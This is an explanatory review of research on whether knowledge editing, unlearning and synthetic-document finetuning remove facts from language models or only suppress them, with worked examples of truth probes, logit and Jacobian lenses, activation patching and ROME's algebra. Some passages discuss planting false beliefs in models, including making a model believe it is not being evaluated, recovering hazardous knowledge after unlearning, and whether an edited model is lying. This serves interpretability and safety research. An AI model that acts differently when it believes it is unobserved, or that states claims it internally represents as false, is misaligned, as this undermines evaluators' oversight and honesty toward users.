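# Do edited and unlearned language models still represent truths they no longer state?

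## What happens when a fact is edited or unlearned, and what might be left behind?

A large language model is a program trained on very large collections of writing to predict how a text continues, and in the process it learns to reproduce many facts. Knowledge editing changes a trained model so that it gives a new answer to a particular factual question. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that completes "Marie Curie discovered" with "radium" before an edit and "krypton" after it.

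In this example, the edit changes the model's answer about Curie from radium to krypton. The link between Curie and radium may be gone, or it may be intact, with something added that keeps it from affecting the output. The model may also answer "krypton" to the direct question but still use the link to radium when someone asks why Curie's notebooks are radioactive. Or the edit may have damaged the model so broadly that an odd answer about Curie is not evidence of how it represents Curie in particular.

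The difference matters to the people who make such changes. Some want to correct an outdated fact or remove personal information, two uses that *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) gives for editing. Others want to remove hazardous knowledge, which somebody else may recover if it is only hidden. Safety researchers also plant falsehoods. For example, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) mentions researchers who want a model to believe it is not in an evaluation, so that it behaves during the test as it would elsewhere. If the model repeats the planted claim without believing it, the test is much less useful.

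### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. This account of how they work follows Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025). A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, from 12 in small models to 96 or more in large ones.

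Each layer has two main components. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text, so that a head at work on the word "discovered" can fetch what earlier layers have gathered at "Curie". The MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron; textbooks also call it a feedforward layer) handles one position at a time and computes something new from the vector it finds there. Neither component overwrites that vector. Each adds its result to it, and at every position a running total builds up from the bottom of the stack to the top. Researchers call this total the residual stream. Leaving out a normalising step, one layer turns the vector x into

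h = x + A + M

where A is the contribution of the attention heads and M is what the MLP layer computes from x + A. The plus signs matter for what follows. A large contribution from one layer can outweigh an earlier one without removing it.

At the last position, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. A standard formula then converts these scores into probabilities. So if the model answers "krypton", we can infer that this token had a high probability at the output, but not what the residual stream carried ten layers earlier.

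A model's weights are the numbers in its matrices. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt. Activations, such as the residual stream, are the numbers the model computes from those weights for a particular prompt. An edit changes the weights, but it can affect an answer only through the activations those weights produce. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, which shifts the weights in many small steps.

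### Three ways to change the answer

Locate-and-edit methods such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit assume that MLP layers work as a kind of lookup memory, in which a vector representing "Marie Curie" retrieves what the model has stored about her. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes ROME as installing one new association with a rank-one update, a very simple kind of change to a matrix, and MEMIT as spreading its changes over several layers. These methods compute a change that makes "krypton" probable after the prompt while disturbing other associations as little as possible. The edit doesn't have to remove the association with radium, because "radium" only has to become less probable than "krypton".

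Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen a body of data, called the forget set. The result is compared with a retain model, trained without the forget set. Actual methods optimise a stand-in for this goal, as the survey in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) shows. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the forget-set text less probable. Other methods reward the reply "I don't know" or a plausible alternative, and RMU pushes the model's internal vectors towards random targets. If the forget set held everything ever written about Curie, a successfully unlearned model would answer like one that had never come across her, presumably with a guess rather than "krypton".

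Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains a model to predict text by writers who take a chosen claim for granted, rather than targeting a particular matrix or question. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) begin with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then writes documents from that world, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks. The researchers fine-tune on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, using the same next-token prediction as in the model's original training. The model could get good at predicting the documents by coming to represent the claim as true, or by learning that documents of a certain sort contain it.

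Researchers usually judge success by output alone. For edits, they have traditionally checked whether the new answer appears on the edited prompt, whether it carries over to paraphrases, and whether answers to unrelated prompts stay the same. Later benchmarks add questions about the consequences of an edit, but they also score outputs. Holmov and colleagues object that claims of "overwriting" a fact rest entirely on this change in behaviour. Lee and colleagues point out that unlearning benchmarks also rely mainly on output measures, although a little fine-tuning can restore knowledge that seemed to be gone. With SDF, the worry is that training can teach a model to say it believes something without believing it. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that behaviour alone cannot prove belief, so they also search the activations for signs that the model represents the claim as false.

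### What could be left inside

Under suppression, the original fact stays in the model, but something blocks it from the output. Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME and MEMIT work this way. They start from earlier research suggesting that a transformer can retrieve the same fact by several routes. Changing one layer should therefore not be enough to remove the fact, yet the edit succeeds. When they switched off a small share of the edited weights, most of the original answers came back.

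Replacement means that the model no longer represents the original fact as true. Slocum and colleagues found signs of this after SDF using a truth probe, a simple classifier that learns from a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. They trained the probe on general knowledge and then applied it to the implanted claims. For most kinds of claim, it classed the falsehood as true and also classed the original truth as false, which is the stronger sign of replacement. The main exceptions were claims that flatly contradict basic knowledge. But a system prompt asserting the false claim, which changes no weights, had a similar effect on the probe. The probe's results therefore cannot show on their own that the original fact has been removed from the model.

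A third possibility is a mixture, in which the model's answer depends on the question. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that included it. Lee and colleagues also found that a single unlearning method erased knowledge to different depths for different types of prompt.

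General damage is easy to mistake for erasure, since a broken model does not say "radium" either. Holmov and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, single ROME edits raised perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and in extreme cases to more than a million. MEMIT barely changed it in the same model. The usual tests can also miss narrower damage. Sutradhar and Roger found that SDF on a single false fact weakened a small model's ability to tell real entities from invented ones, while its accuracy on three standard capability tests stayed level.

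These outcomes lead to different expectations, which the table lists for the Curie edit. Activation patching means copying an activation from one run or model into another and observing the effect on the output. Here, the activation is copied from the edited model into an unedited one.

| Result of the edit | Truth probe | Activation patching | Related questions | Later retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
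| Suppression | Still classes radium as the true answer | At some layers, the copied activations still let the unedited model say "radium" | Many answers still fit radium | Radium returns quickly, even if the new data never mention it |
| Replacement | Classes krypton as true and radium as false | The copied activations no longer support "radium" | Answers fit krypton | The model relearns radium about as slowly as a new fact |
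| Mixture | Verdict shifts with wording or setting | Radium survives for some prompts | Some answers fit radium, others krypton | Radium returns unevenly |
| General damage | Goes wrong on unrelated facts too | Unrelated facts also fail to come through | Errors spread well beyond Curie | Unrelated facts and skills recover along with radium, or fail to |

Unlearning supplies no new answer, so its equivalent of replacement is a model whose activations favour no answer more strongly than the retain model's activations would.

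Each of these tests can mislead. The direction of a patch matters because activations from the unedited model already encode radium and would produce the right answer whatever the edit had done. A strong signal from the edit can also mask a surviving fact in the copied vector, so a failed patch at one layer is weak evidence of erasure. Probes can also suggest that knowledge survives when it doesn't. Slocum and colleagues caution that a probe may distinguish implanted claims from genuine knowledge by some quirk of the training documents, and that a model may represent a claim differently from genuine knowledge without disbelieving it.

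Related questions are an imperfect test because unedited models also fail them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that models do worse when a question reverses the order in which they learned a fact, even though they recognise the right answer just as well in multiple-choice form. If an edited model says that Curie discovered krypton but still names Curie as the discoverer of radium, the edit may have suppressed the original fact. The model may also have stored the two directions separately, with the edit changing only one of them. Retraining can teach any model that Curie discovered radium if the new examples include that fact. The fact's return is informative when the examples leave it out, or when the model recovers it faster than a retain model can learn it.

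### Recoverable, present and used

People who say that an edited model "still knows" the truth may mean any of three claims:

- The truth is **recoverable**: some procedure can get "radium" out of the edited weights.
- The truth is **present**: while the model produces "krypton", its activations carry the information that Curie discovered radium.
- The truth is **used**: the model relies on radium as its own view, for instance when it works out something else from it.

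Evidence that edited facts can be recovered is the easiest to find. Baser and colleagues trained a short prefix, a series of vectors placed in front of the question, on one set of edited facts and tested it on others. It restored the original answer for about four-fifths of them without changing the weights. When the model answered normally, though, the original answer lost support in the later layers. Because the prefix changes the computation, its success shows that the weights can still produce the original answer, but not whether the activations represented it without the prefix. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that recovery does not establish that the old knowledge remains intact in any particular representation.

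Unedited models also sometimes fail to produce facts they store. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one where it first appeared, and as known only if the model answers correctly across several phrasings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the test facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent. Recovering a lost answer from an edited model is therefore less surprising. To attribute the loss to the edit, researchers would need to compare how reliably the same model recalled the same fact before and after it.

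A model can also retain a fact without relying on it. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on documents claiming that cakes bake best at 450°F, where the usual figure is 350°F. In one chain of reasoning, the model mentioned 350°F and acknowledged that it was common advice, but still settled on 450°F. It had retained the true figure but treated it as something other people say. If a probe finds "350°F" in the activations, researchers have to rule out this reading before they can call it the model's own view.

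Whether an edited model is lying depends partly on whether the edit replaced the original fact or suppressed it. A lie differs from an honest mistake in that the speaker believes the statement is false. If the edit replaced radium, "krypton" looks like a mistake. If it suppressed radium, and the model still takes radium to be the true answer as it produces "krypton", the answer is closer to a lie, at least on definitions that don't also require an intention to deceive. But suppression alone doesn't make the answer a lie. If only a specially trained prefix can bring the fact back, and the fact plays no part in the answer, it is more like a name someone has forgotten than one they are concealing.

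Anyone who wants to test a lie detector on such a model must therefore first establish what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers using SDF cannot assume the inserted belief took hold, and that checking it is essentially the same problem as finding out what an untouched model believes. There may not always be a definite answer. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that when a model takes on a persona with the worldview of another era, its internal representation of what is true shifts only partway, leaving the model in a state that is neither plainly honest nor deceptive. Those models had only adopted a role, but an edit could leave a model in the same state.

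## How can researchers read what a model represents apart from what it says?

To learn what a model represents apart from what it says, researchers can read its activations with a truth probe or a "lens" that turns vectors into words. They can also change the activations and see whether the model's answer changes. Reading is easier, but it can turn up information the model never uses.

### How a truth probe works

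To build a truth probe, researchers start with simple statements known to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan". They run each statement through the model and save the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer, usually at the last word or the full stop. Information in these models flows only forwards through the text, so the end of the statement is the first place where the model could have processed all of it. The researchers then train a classifier to separate the vectors of true statements from those of false ones. The classifier doesn't see the text, and training it doesn't change the model. Finally, they test the probe on a new topic, because a probe trained only on statements about cities may have learned a pattern specific to cities rather than one that tracks truth in general.

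In its simplest form, the probe turns a vector h into a probability that the statement is true:

p = σ(w · (h − m)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here m is the average of all the training vectors, and w is a list of weights that researchers call the truth direction. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, which gives a score. The function σ converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1, and a score of zero becomes 0.5. Logistic regression adjusts w until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The difference-of-means method instead sets w to the average true vector minus the average false one.

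Real vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose that two true training statements have the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 0), and two false ones have (0, 0) and (−1, −1). The averages are (1.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). Their difference is w = (2, 1), and their midpoint is m = (0.5, 0). A statement at (x, y) scores 2(x − 0.5) + y. The table applies this probe to two statements about Curie, before any edit and after each of two imaginary edits.

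| State of the model | "Curie discovered radium" | "Curie discovered krypton" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (1.5, 0.5), score 2.5, p = 0.92 | (−0.5, −0.5), score −2.5, p = 0.08 |
| After suppression | (0.5, 2.5), score 2.5, p = 0.92 | (0.5, −2.5), score −2.5, p = 0.08 |
| After replacement | (−0.5, −0.5), score −2.5, p = 0.08 | (1.5, 0.5), score 2.5, p = 0.92 |

Under suppression, the edit has moved both vectors a long way, but in a direction that doesn't affect the probe's truth scores. The radium vector moved by (−1, 2), which changes its score by 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. Later layers could use this movement to produce "krypton" even though the truth scores are unchanged. Under replacement, the two statements have changed places. Real edits may not be this clean, so a single fact is weak evidence, and researchers count how often the probe's verdict flips across many facts.

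### The founding studies

On hard questions, people may not know which labels are right. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked for a truth direction without using any. They wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No", and saved a vector for each version. From each "Yes" vector they subtracted the average "Yes" vector, and they did the same for "No", so that the probe couldn't simply read off the last word. Then they searched for a direction that made this quantity small:

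(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's probabilities for the two versions. The first term is small when they add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. The second is small when one of them is near 0, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. This method, Contrast-Consistent Search or CCS, averaged 71.2 percent accuracy over five models and ten datasets, against 67.2 percent for the models' own calibrated answers.

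Burns and colleagues also ran a test that resembles the situation of an edited model. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one to prompt more wrong answers. In UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, the accuracy of the answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS, which reads the model's activations, went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The prefix made the model's answers worse without degrading the information inside it. This is evidence about only one model, because the prefix did not mislead most of the others.

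In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 sentences on six topics, each labelled true or false. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, on a model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. The probe's average accuracy was between 71 and 83 percent, depending on the model. Showing the model a few labelled examples and asking whether a new sentence was true barely beat chance. In OPT-6.7b, which has 32 layers, the probe reached 71 percent at layer 20 but only 64 percent at the last layer, which mostly serves to predict the next word.

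A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the direction the probe has found. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this by changing the model's activations. Their prompt listed some statements, each followed by "TRUE" or "FALSE", and ended with one for the model to label. They added the truth direction to the activations for false statements, subtracted it from those for true ones, and measured the shift in the model's label. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels a false statement "TRUE" as confidently as it would a true one.

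In LLaMA-2-13B, researchers took a difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and their negations and applied it to statements about Spanish vocabulary. It scored 0.85 for making the model treat false statements as true and 0.97 for the reverse. A logistic-regression direction from the same data scored 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. So two probes can be equally accurate even when the model relies much more on one probe's direction than on the other's.

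In the same experiments, Marks and Tegmark also trained a direction on nonfactual text that differed only in whether the last word was likely. This direction classified truth worse than chance on some datasets, yet it scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the intervention. They note that truth and likelihood are closely correlated in the vocabulary statements, but they list the result among those they could not explain. A direction that changes the model's verdict therefore does not necessarily represent truth.

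### Probes and the word "not"

The best-known objection to truth probes is Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe on LLaMA 30b, where it classified scientific facts with 81 to 83 percent accuracy. When they negated the same kind of sentence, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, worse than guessing. Training the probe on the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies raised accuracy only to between 53 and 60 percent. Their version of CCS scored 50 to 57 percent and had mostly learned to spot which sentence contained the negation.

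A score below chance suggests that the probe responds to how well the earth, the sun and orbiting go together, regardless of how "not" changes the sentence's meaning. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains how this can happen with CCS. CCS subtracts the averages to remove the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, then treats the next most prominent difference as knowledge, though it may be something else.

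In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues (2024) responded directly to Levinstein and Herrmann. They found two directions where earlier probes had looked for one. The first separates true from false statements in the same way with or without "not", while negation reverses the separation along the second. A probe trained only on plain statements can mix the two directions and then fail on negated statements. A classifier that accounted for both directions separated simple true and false statements with 94 percent accuracy.

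*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) gives the fullest answer because it tracks the failure across layers. It measures probes by AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, but by the middle layers it did well on both kinds. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had looked, their two directions mattered about equally. By the middle layers, the direction that ignores negation dominated and the one that flips with negation had weakened.

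This suggests that the failure comes from reading the model's layers too early, before "not" has been processed. But that doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, since they probed layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. Late layers may have a separate problem. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe while asking models "Is the proposed answer correct?" and then changed the last word to "incorrect". At the final layer, AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.650.

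To find out why, they compared vectors for the same input under different instructions. The vectors differed mostly along a few directions (a median of eight), which they interpreted as relating to how the model must phrase its reply. When they removed those directions from the probe, AUROC returned to 0.802. The disturbance arose mainly in later layers, after the judgment was already readable. They negated the question, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann negated the statement, so the explanation may not apply to Levinstein and Herrmann's results. It does fit the general pattern that middle layers are better to probe.

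Some of the errors may also come from the models themselves. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models give the same answer when a prompt is negated in 37 to 71 percent of cases, for example by giving "Madrid" as a city that is not the capital of Spain. If a model has ignored the word "not", an accurate reading of its activations should show the same error.

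Researchers can test an edited model by training probes at several layers on both plain and negated statements, then checking how the probes classify "Marie Curie did not discover radium". If the edit has only suppressed the original fact, they should classify this sentence as false.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

Researchers use a probe to classify statements they have written, whereas a lens lists the words an activation makes more likely, so it can show "radium" even when the prompt doesn't contain it.

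The older one is the logit lens, which Sutradhar and Roger credit to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The lens applies the model's output matrix to the vector at a middle layer instead of the final one. After "Marie Curie discovered", a researcher can follow the scores of "radium" and "krypton" from layer to layer. One possible sign of suppression is that the score of "radium" rises in the middle layers and then drops as "krypton" overtakes it. The method assumes that middle layers represent information in the same coordinates as the final layer. That is reasonable for layers near the end of the model, but in earlier layers the readout is often meaningless.

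The Jacobian lens corrects for the change of coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They calculate how a tiny nudge to the vector at layer ℓ would move the final-layer vectors, at the same position and at all later ones. The matrix of these sensitivities is a Jacobian. They average it over positions and over a thousand ordinary prompts to get one matrix per layer, J_ℓ, and then read an activation h as

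lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

where W is the model's output matrix, norm is its usual normalising step and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves h as it is, the formula becomes the logit lens. Averaging over many prompts picks out what an activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later, so the words at the top of the list don't have to be the next ones in the text.

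In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy out a sentence about a painting while silently computing 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one, though neither appeared in the output. To check that such readouts reflect something that affects the model's answers, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport. The lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer component of the activations with a rugby component of equal size, the model reported rugby. The directions that the lens reads accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance in a concept's vector. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping all the rest.

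Two of their other findings limit what a lens can show about an edited fact. First, a concept appeared in the lens more often when the model was told to ignore it than when the prompt didn't mention it. If a prompt contains the word "radium", finding it in the lens is no evidence that the model treats radium as the answer. Second, information can shape an answer without appearing in the lens. When the model continued a passage about past events, its next word fit the past tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only if the prompt included a question about the time. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a similar gap for the logit lens, which could not decode certain directions that steered models' output.

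In its basic form, the Jacobian lens also has no direction for a name that the model splits into several tokens. It replaces all the remaining layers with a linear approximation, which creates a systematic bias that Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. Its advantage over the plain logit lens may depend on the model. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These are smaller versions of the GPT-2 XL model that Holmov and colleagues edited. Anyone using a lens on an edited model should first confirm that it recovers known facts from the unedited version.

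### Activation patching

Patching replaces part of a model's computation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure for a single model. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". They run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the activation at one chosen place with the saved one and let the remaining layers run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. Repeating this for every layer and position maps where the information matters.

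Copying activations from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't shows which activations are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the opposite direction shows which are necessary to keep it. If a model retrieves "Rome" by two independent routes, spoiling either one leaves the answer intact, so a search for necessary parts finds neither. Models also compensate for lost components, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70 percent of a lost contribution. This matters for edited facts because the case for suppression depends partly on the idea that a transformer has several routes to the same answer.

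Edited models allow a second version of the experiment, in which the prompt stays the same and the weights differ. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes this setup from the first. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) run a donor model and a receiver model on the same text. At one layer, they replace the receiver's residual stream with the donor's at every token position, then let the receiver's remaining layers run as usual. They repeat this for each layer. An edited model has the same shape as the original, so vectors can be moved between them without conversion. *Patchscopes* (2024) had to learn a mapping to move vectors between models of different sizes.

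Suppose researchers patch activations from the edited model into the original model. If the original model still answers "radium", the activations contained enough information for its upper layers to reach that answer, though this may be very little. A patch below the edited layers always succeeds, because the two models compute the same thing there. Even just above those layers, the activations may hold only the identity of Marie Curie, and the original model's intact layers may then retrieve "radium". Researchers therefore need a baseline, which is the result of patching from a model that never learned the fact. In unlearning studies, the retain model can provide this baseline, and the Unlearning Depth Score of Lee and colleagues expresses the comparison as a single number.

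Copying activations in the other direction, from the original model into the edited one, is ambiguous for a different reason. Sharma and Trivedi warn that if the old behaviour returns, the change may lie in the layers that the patch replaced, or the later layers may be unable to overcome the activations they received. To locate the change, researchers also need to show that activations from the edited model produce the new behaviour in the original. In Sharma and Trivedi's experiments, some behaviours took many more fine-tuned layers to produce than to remove.

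The position of the patch also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) exchanged activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2. Exchanging them over the words of the text did not transfer the difference between the two versions at any of 12 layers, but exchanging them at the positions after the text did so from layer 14 upwards. Fine-tuning seems to have left the model's representation of the text much as it was and changed how the model used it. Patching only the text would have shown no effect of training, while a researcher who patched only the later positions could have concluded that the original representation was gone.

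Some hybrids in that study moved further from the base model than the fine-tuned model had. Combining two networks creates a third, with its own effects. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) names two known causes of misleading results: activations unlike those the receiving model normally processes, and pathways that are inactive until the patch activates them. Researchers can check for such errors by running the same patch on unedited facts. If those answers change too, the result for Curie is unreliable.

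### Telling a fact from its traces

**Information can be decodable without being used.** Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Someone who reverses every tip will forecast well using only what the uncle says, but the forecasts are not what he believes. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions from the philosopher Harding: an activation pattern represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses that information in its task, and the pattern can misrepresent.

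Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, measured how often one of the first two conditions holds without the other. In six Pythia models, saved at eight stages of training, a probe could read a target variable almost perfectly from the earliest stage. Yet in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, pushing activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing them in a random direction. Similarly, in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying one readable plane of a fine-tuned model's activations into the base model raised accuracy only from 36.3 to 37.3 percent, while copying a small set of other directions raised it to 73 percent.

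Researchers can test whether a direction affects a model's answers by pushing the model's activations along it and comparing the effect with that of random directions of equal strength. Jang and colleagues also compared against directions fitted to shuffled labels. When the reply was "Yes" or "No", their real direction moved models towards the matching verdict in all 14 combinations of model and dataset, while the comparison directions had almost no effect. A null result is weaker evidence, because a variable might still act through a direction that wasn't tested. Xun, for example, deliberately used only the simplest possible push, at a single place. Even a positive result shows only that the model can respond to the direction. To test whether an edited model relies on information about radium, a researcher could remove that information from its activations and see if its explanation of Curie's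 radioactive notebooks changes.

**A probe may track what people commonly say.** Levinstein and Herrmann list about a dozen properties that coincide with truth in the usual training sets, such as being true and commonly believed, or being true or asserted in textbooks. Marks and Tegmark accept that their simple statements can't separate truth from common belief, but they ruled out a related explanation, that the probe measures how likely the text is. Among their negated vocabulary statements, the true ones were usually less probable (a correlation of −0.89), and probes trained on likelihood did badly where likelihood and truth diverged. An equivalent control for common belief would use popular misconceptions and little-known truths, limited to cases the unedited model clearly gets right. Without it, a high score for radium after an edit could mean that the model still represents the fact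 that people credit Curie with discovering radium.

**A probe may track claims in the context.** Poulis and colleagues cite work in which placing a premise before a statement shifted the probe's output for that statement, and they found that even an instruction to judge correctness alters the truth direction. So prompts for an edited model should not mention the original or edited answer outside the statement being tested, and their wording should be the same before and after the edit. Slocum and colleagues provide a useful control by putting the false claim in a system prompt and leaving the weights unchanged.

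**An edit may make the probe unreliable.** A probe trained on the original model relies on vectors staying roughly where they were. In the two-dimensional example, suppose an edit lowers the first entry of every vector by 2, which lowers every score by 4. Radium falls from 2.5 to −1.5 and krypton from −2.5 to −6.5, so the probe now classes both as false, even though the edit shifted all statements equally. Researchers can detect this problem by checking unrelated true statements, whose scores also drop. Recomputing the average m on the edited model fixes this simple case, and comparing the two statements with each other also helps, since radium still scores higher. If the edit has rotated the truth direction, researchers need to train a new probe.

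A new probe trained on the edited model has the opposite weakness, because it could recognise implanted claims solely by a trace of the fine-tuning. Sharma and Trivedi cite earlier evidence that narrow fine-tuning leaves a difference in the activations that a linear method can detect. Researchers should therefore train the probe only on facts that the edit didn't target. The adversarial probes that Slocum and colleagues train to pick out implanted claims need a further control, such as true facts implanted by the same procedure. If a probe also separates these facts from ordinary truths, it is detecting the implanting procedure.

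Sutradhar and Roger use a related design for the Jacobian lens. They fit the lens once, on the original model, and measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appear in the middle layers while a trained model answers. They also test each model on false claims it was never trained on. A low score for the implanted claim is informative only if the score stays high for these other claims.

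## Do surgical edits such as ROME and MEMIT erase the original fact?

ROME and MEMIT overwrite what one part of a network returns for one subject, but they leave most of the model's weights unchanged, and several research groups have recovered the original answer from edited models. It is much less clear whether an edited model still represents "radium" while it answers "krypton", because most of the experiments remove or disturb the edit before testing for the original answer.

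### How ROME computes an edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) after testing where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored selected activations from a run without the noise. Restoring a single residual-stream vector at the last token of the name, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. They concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later carries the result to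 the end of the prompt.

An MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. ROME treats W's input as a key and its output as a value. If the columns of K are the keys of many subjects and the columns of V are their values, then W is a memory in which WK ≈ V. Editing a fact requires one new key-value pair.

The key k stands for the subject. To compute k, ROME runs the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "Marie Curie" and averages the vectors that enter W at the last token of her name.

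The value v represents the new fact. A gradient search looks for a v that makes the model continue "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" when v replaces the MLP layer's output at her name. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Marie Curie is a", so that the model still describes her as a scientist. The objective has no term for radium, which becomes less likely only because probabilities must add up to one.

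The last step changes W so that it returns v for k and disturbs the other pairs as little as possible:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk = v

Meng and colleagues assume that the original W was already the best least-squares fit, which means that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier Λ, a vector still to be found, gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ leaves

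(Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ, and so Ŵ = W + Λuᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k

Putting this into Ŵk = v gives Λ = (v − Wk) / (uᵀk). The numerator is the difference between the target value v and the value W returned for k before the edit. The product of a column and a row, Λuᵀ, is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name. ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

### A worked example

Suppose each key and value has only two entries. The first entry of a value pushes the model towards "radium" and the second towards "krypton". The memory holds Marie Curie, whose key is (1, 0), and William Ramsay, who discovered krypton and whose key is (0, 1). The original matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), so it returns (2, 0) for Curie and (0, 2) for Ramsay.

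Let the search return v = (0, 3). With these two keys, C is the identity matrix and u = (1, 0). Then Λ = (0, 3) − (2, 0) = (−2, 3), and the edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (3, 2).

| Subject | Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 3) |
| William Ramsay | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Pierre Curie | (0.8, 0.6) | (1.6, 1.2) | (0, 3.6) |

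The edited matrix's output for Marie Curie gives no support to radium, and Ramsay's value is unchanged. Pierre Curie's key was not among the stored keys and resembles Marie's, so the edit shifts his answer in the same direction.

But W is one matrix in one layer, and each layer adds its result to the residual stream. Suppose another, unedited layer contributes (1, 0) for Marie Curie. The total was (3, 0) before the edit and is (1, 3) after it. The model now outputs "krypton", but the stream still contains some support for radium. So an edit can erase an association from the matrix it changes while other layers still contribute a weaker signal for it. Whether this happens in real models depends on how much the other layers contribute and whether later layers still do so after reading an altered stream, neither of which can be determined from the algebra.

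### How MEMIT and AlphaEdit differ

*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) describes a method shared by ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, in which gradient descent finds a target vector and a linear calculation then writes it into the weights. *EvoEdit* (2025) notes that MEMIT's closed-form solution can handle large batches of facts. In GPT-2 XL, MEMIT spreads the change over five consecutive layers out of 48.

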